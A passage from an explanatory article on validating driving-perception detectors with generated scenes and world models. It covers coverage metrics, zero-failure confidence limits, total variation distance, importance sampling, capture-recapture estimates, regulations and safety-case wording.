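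The researchers then measured the correlation between each program's performance in the simulator and in the world model, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They did the same for how often each program failed at each stage.

| Compared with the simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
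| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| The simulator, run a second time | 0.942 | 0.903 |

DW05 agreed best with the simulator on success rates but barely agreed with it on where the programs failed. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, a program failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, another of the world models, those figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have tried to fix the placing rather than the grasping.

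The models' rates for the two types of error were also off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6.1 points between two runs of the simulator. The models smoothed out sudden changes too. Zhang and colleagues picked 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a program's success rate differed sharply, and in 95.2% of 420 comparisons the world model showed a smaller difference than the simulator. In the simulator, one program always succeeded with a bottle at one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Only two of the seven models showed any decline, and in both it was 20 points instead of 100.

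Each correlation rests on only five programs, and none of the world models matched the success rates closely. The benchmark therefore can't show what a model with nearly perfect rates would get wrong. It also tests robot arms, whose failures develop over many steps. Still, the remedy can be applied to detectors with little extra work. A tester should compare failures at several distances and by type, such as missed pedestrians, wrong classes and badly placed boxes. In the recapture test, a missed cyclist that comes back as a cyclist labelled "pedestrian" should count as lost.

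### Counting the conditions that a test reached

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a test campaign instead of a generator. The tester first lists the conditions to cover, such as a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night. The method records these requested conditions, the realised conditions that appear in the generated runs, and the valid conditions, which are the realised ones that remain after removing duplicates and runs spoiled by simulation faults.

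Suppose the list has 20 conditions and the prompts cover all of them. The generator produces 16, and 12 of those have at least one valid run. Coverage measured from the prompts alone would be 100%, but realised coverage is 16/20, or 80%, and valid coverage is 12/20, or 60%.

Cui and colleagues measured how often DriveArena, a driving simulator that combines a traffic simulation with a generator of camera images, fully realised the scenarios requested of it. They used two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, and six prompts, including one for fog at dawn with cyclists and another for a lane closed for construction. They ran each combination at two run lengths, with 15 attempts each, for a total of 360 requests. DriveArena fully realised 304 of these and partly realised the other 56.

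| Driving program | Length of run | Requests | Fully realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 84 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 |
| VAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 90 |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 |

Longer runs failed more often, and in one combination UniAD never responded. On a second set of routes, 74 of 80 requests were fully realised. These counts mainly measure whether a run completed with the driving program taking part. Cui and colleagues caution that they did not test visual realism, so the requested cyclists may never have appeared in some of the 304 runs.

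Another of their experiments shows more clearly why validity needs checking. Among 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, such as collisions and hard braking, 690 came from faults in the simulation. When a program chose 100 events to cover as many conditions as possible, it picked 58 invalid ones and only 17 valid failures. When it chose the riskiest events instead, it picked 100 valid failures, but they covered few conditions. The method of Cui and colleagues picked 99 valid failures and no invalid events, and it covered nearly as many conditions as the first program. This result depends on the labels, however. When they re-examined 141 labels, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mostly because it was unclear which failures counted as duplicates.

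They also propose a rule for when to stop testing. A campaign can stop when, over the most recent runs,

- valid coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount,
- fewer new types of valid failure have appeared than a chosen number,
- the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrower than a chosen width.

The rule also requires a low share of invalid runs and coverage of every required condition. In a test on an artificial mixture of valid and invalid runs, it stopped after 66 runs, compared with 109 for a method based only on coverage.

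This is a sensible rule for deciding when more runs from the same generator are no longer useful, but it does not cover conditions that nobody listed. Suppose the list contains ordinary traffic, pedestrians at night and loaded cyclists, all of which the generator in the four-kind example can produce. New types of failure then stop appearing because the generator never draws an overturned lorry, the interval narrows around a failure rate that is too low, and the rule ends the campaign before anyone finds the lorry failures. If someone adds overturned lorries to the list, the rule keeps the campaign open, because that condition stays uncovered however many runs the generator makes.

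Testers therefore need to check the list itself against new recordings and accident reports. They can sort 1,000 new scenes into the listed conditions and count those that fit none. If seven don't fit, the list misses about 0.7% of ordinary driving, and those seven scenes are the first candidates to add.

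## What a search that finds no failure can and cannot show

A tester can check the list of conditions against new recordings, run the search until the stopping rule ends it, and still find no detector failures. What this result proves depends on how the search chose its images, but it nearly always proves less about real roads than you would expect from the number of clean images.

One failure refutes the claim that a detector never misses a cyclist, provided a person has looked at the image and agrees that it shows a cyclist. A million images without a failure don't prove the claim, because the detector could fail on the next one. They only support a claim about the images that the search could have drawn, a caveat that Wiles and colleagues attached to their own method.

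A single failure weakens a claim about rates much less. If none of 3,000 random images makes the detector fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per 1,000, and one failure raises it to 1.6 per 1,000.

### Random samples and the 3/n rule

If the detector fails on a share p of a generator's images, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for any rare event. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

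(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If p were above the rule's bound, more than 95% of such searches would find at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of zero complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true risk could still be 3%.

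In the example with four scene kinds, the detector fails on 0.52 of every 1,000 generated scenes, so a random search of 3,000 scenes has a 21% chance of finding no failure. The tester would then report an upper limit of 1 failure per 1,000 scenes. That limit holds for generated scenes but not for real ones, where the detector fails on 1.35 of every 1,000.

Testing on more generated images can make the error larger. After retraining on generated images, the detector in the example fails only on overturned lorries, at a rate of 500 per million real scenes. It then has no failures on a million generated scenes, so the calculated upper limit on its failure rate drops to 3 per million.

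The rule also requires n to count independent images. A tester's 3,000 images might be weather and light variations like those of Ren and colleagues, with seven made from each of about 430 recordings. If the detector treated all seven versions of a recording alike, n would be about 430 and the limit about 7 per 1,000. The images also have to be new. A tester who retrains the detector on its failures and reruns the same images will probably find no failures, but that is very weak evidence about how the detector will perform on new images.

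### Adding the distance between real and generated scenes

In principle, a tester can repair the limit by measuring how far the generated scenes are from real ones. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If A is the set of images on which the detector fails, then

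real failure rate ≤ generated failure rate + d(P, Q).

If generated scenes of each kind look like real ones, d for the four scene kinds is half the sum of the differences in share, ½ × (0.010 + 0.003 + 0.006 + 0.001) = 0.01. Adding d raises the upper limit after 3,000 clean scenes from 1 to 11 per 1,000, which is above the true rate of 1.35. The limit is loose because it allows for a detector that fails on every scene the generator underproduces. By the shortfall identity, the actual gap is 0.83 per 1,000, but a tester can't calculate it without the detector's real miss rates. More clean scenes can't bring the limit below 10 per 1,000, the value of d.

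For images, no method can determine d from samples. Hore and Barber (2026) proved this for continuous data in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. If a method's upper limit on d is correct at least 95% of the time for every pair of distributions, then at least 95% of the time that limit must be 1, the largest possible distance, even when the distributions are identical. More data don't help, and the theorem holds even when each data point is a single number.

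A generator could store 10³⁰ real photographs and return a random one each time. A million images from it would look like a million fresh photographs, with practically no chance of a repeat. But if real photographs follow a continuous distribution, any finite list has probability zero under it, so the total variation distance between the generator and the real distribution is 1. No finite sample can rule out every generator of this kind, because the list could always be longer.

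Digital images aren't strictly continuous, since each colour value is one of 256 levels, but there are too many possible images for a reliable estimate of d to be practical. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, with K possible outcomes, such an estimate takes far more than K/log K samples. For a 512 × 512 colour image, K has about 1.9 million digits. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves that the number of samples needed grows in the same way for a seemingly easier task, deciding whether a distribution is close to uniform or far from it.

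Proving that a generator is far from reality is much easier, because any event with different probabilities under P and Q gives a lower limit on d. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gets such limits from a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. If a classifier separates an equal mix of real and generated street scenes with 95% accuracy, d is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. The repaired limit then exceeds 900 failures per 1,000 scenes and is useless. This could easily happen with a good generator, since the classifier may need only a faint texture that makes no difference to the detector. A classifier with 50% accuracy doesn't prove that d is small, because a better one might separate the samples. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same link between accuracy and d to estimate d itself, but its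 theory covers Gaussian distributions and the related exponential family, which don't include street images.

Hore and Barber propose a weaker distance for which samples do give an upper limit. They add the same kind of random noise to both sets of data and compare the noisy versions. Noise can only bring two distributions closer together, so the distance can be small after adding noise even if it was large before. The result would apply to a detector if the same noise were added to all its camera images, on the road as well as in the test. Noise strong enough to give a useful limit might also hide a pedestrian 10 pixels tall.

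### Guided searches and weighted estimates

Random sampling is far too slow for the failure rates that matter in traffic. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) puts the human accident rate that a self-driving car should beat at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, close to the American rate of road deaths. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive 200 million miles without an accident to show that it does as well.

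Guided search is faster than random sampling, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it. An evolutionary search that tries 3,000 images may start from 30 of them and never get far from those, or it may be much stronger evidence than 3,000 random images. We can't tell which from the number of images.

A tester can measure how well the search finds faults by running it on a detector with known faults, such as an older version. Suppose it finds 18 of 20. If the tester gave the new version a 50% chance of having such a fault, a clean search should lower that probability to about 9%. This figure applies only to faults like those 20, and the generator must be able to produce inputs that expose all of them.

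To get a failure rate from a guided search, the tester has to use importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in the distribution of interest and s(x) its probability under the search. Each failure then counts p(x)/s(x) instead of 1:

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ), summed over the scenes where the detector fails.

Suppose a tester requests a cyclist with a large load in 500 of 1,000 scenes, and the detector misses 25 of them. Loaded cyclists appear in 0.9% of real driving, so each failure gets a weight of 0.009/0.5 = 0.018. Together the failures contribute 25 × 0.018/1,000, or 0.45 failures per 1,000 scenes, which is the correct rate for real roads. If the tester instead uses 0.3%, the share of loaded cyclists in the generator's own output, the result is 0.15, the rate on generated scenes.

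The calculation needs both probabilities. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, assume that the tester knows the distribution of the inputs. The tester does know it for a generator's latent input, which is Gaussian, so weighting gives the failure rate on the generator's output. Nobody knows the probability of a real street image, so weights on latent inputs can't produce a failure rate for real driving. For many guided searches, s is also unknown. When Seo and colleagues steer a latent input through 20 rounds of optimisation, there is no simple way to compute how likely the search was to end at the input it found.

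Weights can't make up for scenes that the search never produces. For overturned lorries, s is zero and the ratio is undefined. The search never produces one for the tester to weight, so the sum comes out too low without any visible error.

An estimate can also look settled when s is tiny but not zero. Arief and colleagues prove this for a number X drawn from a standard bell curve, with failures in both tails. Suppose the system fails when X is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is 1.38 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the lower tail. A search that has found only the upper tail samples from a bell curve centred on 4, where −3 is seven standard deviations away. With 10,000 samples, the tester gets an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 2%, but the true probability is 44 times as high. The weighted estimate is still correct on average over endless repetitions,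 but only because about one draw in 800 billion lands below −3 and gets a weight of at least 485 million.

Common algorithms can miss a failure region and still appear accurate. In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution toward the failures found so far. Its simplest version found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, yet its apparent error was below 5% in all but the most extreme setting. Another standard method, adaptive multilevel splitting, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well when its sampling distribution had two centres, but a tester doesn't usually know how many failure regions there are.

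They estimate an upper limit instead. A neural network learns a region large enough to contain every failure, and the tester estimates the probability of the whole region, so errors in learning it can only raise the result. To guarantee that no failure lies outside the region, they assume that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is roughly true when one car follows another, because harder braking by the car in front is more dangerous. In the car-following test, 1,000 simulation runs took about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain random sampling. The latent input of an image generator has no such order, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) estimates the probability directly and reports sampling hundreds of times as efficient for rare events. The paper includes a plan to run both methods side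 by side, which is a good idea because a direct estimate can again miss a region of failures.

### What two generators miss together

A search with a second generator lets a tester estimate how many failures both searches missed. This is capture-recapture, the ecologists' method for counting animals. Suppose a search with generator A finds 40 kinds of detector failure and a search with generator B finds 30, and 20 kinds are on both lists. Search A found 20 of B's 30 kinds, or two-thirds. If A also found two-thirds of all the kinds that exist, the total is

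40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two searches found 50 different kinds between them, so about ten remain. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about five either way.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a kind of failure that A found than one that A missed. Generators trained on the same recordings break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, and both generators can produce the same 60 but not the other 40. The searches could return the same numbers as above, and the tester would expect ten unfound kinds when there are 50.

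The size of the error follows from the covariance, as it did for programs that fail together. Let a and b be the shares of all failure kinds that the two searches find, and let C be the covariance between being found by A and being found by B. The estimated total is then the true total multiplied by

ab / (ab + C).

With a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and an overlap of 0.2, C is 0.08 and the factor is 0.6. Separate training data would lower C but probably not to zero, because some failures are easier to find than others with any generator. Testers should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. However, generators with very different strengths, such as one trained on web video and a hand-built simulator, can have a negative C, which makes the estimate too high, the safer error.

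If neither search finds a failure, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and the method gives no estimate. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds, because narrower kinds overlap less and raise it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that when one learned model judges another, its value as evidence depends on whether it is independent enough of the system under test and whether its simulations cover the relevant driving conditions. The survey also warns that when components share data and internal representations, a single cause can disable both, which is known as common-mode failure.

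### Claims that a clean search does support

A tester can compare two versions of a detector on the same generated images without knowing the real failure rate. Suppose the versions disagree on 12 images, and the new one is right on 11. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen in about 0.6% of such comparisons. The comparison is fair only if the images don't come from a search guided by the old version's mistakes, because those images would favour the new version even if it was no better overall.

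The comparison covers only scenes the generator produces. Suppose the new version misses 2% of loaded cyclists, down from 5%, but 90% of overturned lorries, up from 50%. Its failure rate on generated scenes falls by 0.09 per 1,000, while its real failure rate rises by 0.13 per 1,000.

Regression checks give more certain results than a search that finds no failure. The tester stores every image that exposed a confirmed failure and runs each new version of the detector on all of them. A failure shows that an old fault has returned, while a clean run shows only that the detector handles these particular images.

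Claims about listed conditions can also support a limit for real roads if the tester counts every untested condition as a failure. For example, the tester might request 3,000 images each of ordinary traffic, pedestrians at night and loaded cyclists, and the retrained detector might pass them all. For all three limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about 4.1/n instead of 3/n.

| Scene kind | Real share | Clean images | Upper limit on misses | Most real failures per 1,000 scenes |
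|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.950 | 3,000 | 0.14% | 1.30 |
| Pedestrians at night | 0.040 | 3,000 | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Cyclists with large loads | 0.009 | 3,000 | 0.14% | 0.01 |
| Overturned lorries | 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| All | 1 | 9,000 | | 2.36 |

The total of about 2.4 per 1,000 is well above the true rate of 0.5, but far below the 11 that the total variation distance gave. The table also shows what to test next. Testing ten times as many images of ordinary traffic would cut the total to 1.2, almost all of it from the lorries. Only photographs of real lorries, a staged scene on a test track or a hand-built simulation can reduce that part.

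This limit rests on the assumption that a generated scene is at least as hard for the detector as a real one of the same kind. That assumption was badly wrong for the Persian cats in Wiles and colleagues' study, so a tester should check it with the recapture test before using the table.

### Standards and rules

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", concerns harm from systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a detector that never learned to recognise overturned lorries. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Manufacturers have to find unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from any that remain is acceptably low, but they don't have to prove that none remain.

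A search that finds a failure turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, which engineers can then address. A search that finds none is evidence that few unknown hazards remain among the scenes the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce scenes with lorries, for example, hazards involving them stay unknown.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must use evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless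 vehicles* (2026).

The rules leave much of the argument to the manufacturer. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed on 10 June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A generator's gaps belong in that document. The site also records draft guidance on simulation credibility, due for further work in September 2026, and discussions about letting virtual tests replace some physical ones under other UN rules.

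### A proposed ladder for world-model simulators

Existing procedures for establishing a simulator's credibility assume that engineers built it from physics and can check each part. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a learned world model needs its own checks because it is an untested product of training. They propose five levels of checks, each requiring the ones below it.

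| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The videos look realistic and stay coherent over time |
| L1 | Different driving actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within declared conditions and for a declared length of video, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell failures of the simulator from failures of the driving program |
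| L4 | Within the declared conditions, results in the simulator predict results on real roads |

Only at L4 does a result count as evidence of safety, and only within the declared conditions.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving generators, Vista and the newer Epona, using 400 clips spread over eight manoeuvres. A separate network estimated which manoeuvre and path each generated video showed. Vista's videos were closer to real footage on two of three realism scores, but Epona followed instructions better, showing the requested manoeuvre in 54% of cases, against 33% for Vista and 12.5% by chance. Epona stayed within 1.8 metres of the requested path for 3.2 seconds on average, and Vista for 1.6 seconds. A hard stop from 100 km/h takes about three seconds, so on average Vista drifts more than 1.8 metres off the path before the car would stop.

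The reversal is good evidence that realistic pictures don't guarantee correct reactions, although two models can't show how often one occurs without the other. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark and Epona's from a new conversion of the instructions. The tests also didn't cover L2's main requirements, since nobody checked the reactions against real vehicle movements or tested whether the models refuse unfamiliar inputs.

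The ladder helps less with missing scenes. At L2 a simulator should refuse an unusual request, which prevents misleading results on that request. But if no one requests an overturned lorry and the generator never produces one, the simulator has nothing to refuse. A simulator could reach L4 within its declared conditions even if those conditions leave out a third of real failures. Developers would also have to check the declared conditions against fresh recordings, as testers do with a list of conditions.

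### Wording for a safety case

The following statement fits the retrained detector in the example, assuming reviewers have also sorted 3,000 fresh recorded scenes and found none outside the four kinds. By the 3/n rule, up to 1 scene in 1,000 could still be of another kind.

> The manufacturer tested this version of the detector on 9,000 generated images that neither the detector nor its developers had used before, with 3,000 each of ordinary traffic, pedestrians at night and cyclists with large loads. The detector missed no road user that it should have found. With 95% confidence, it fails on at most 1.4 in 1,000 images of each kind from this generator. The generator cannot draw overturned lorries, which appear in about 1 in 1,000 real scenes, and up to another 1 in 1,000 real scenes may belong to a kind that nobody has listed. If all these scenes are counted as failures, the detector fails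 on at most 3.4 in 1,000 real scenes, with at least 90% confidence. This limit assumes that generated images are as hard for the detector as real images of the same kind, an assumption the safety case tests separately on real failures. The generator and the detector learned partly from the same recordings, so they may share weaknesses that this test cannot reveal. The manufacturer does not present the result as evidence that the detector never fails. Track tests with overturned lorries and monitoring on the road must supply the missing evidence.
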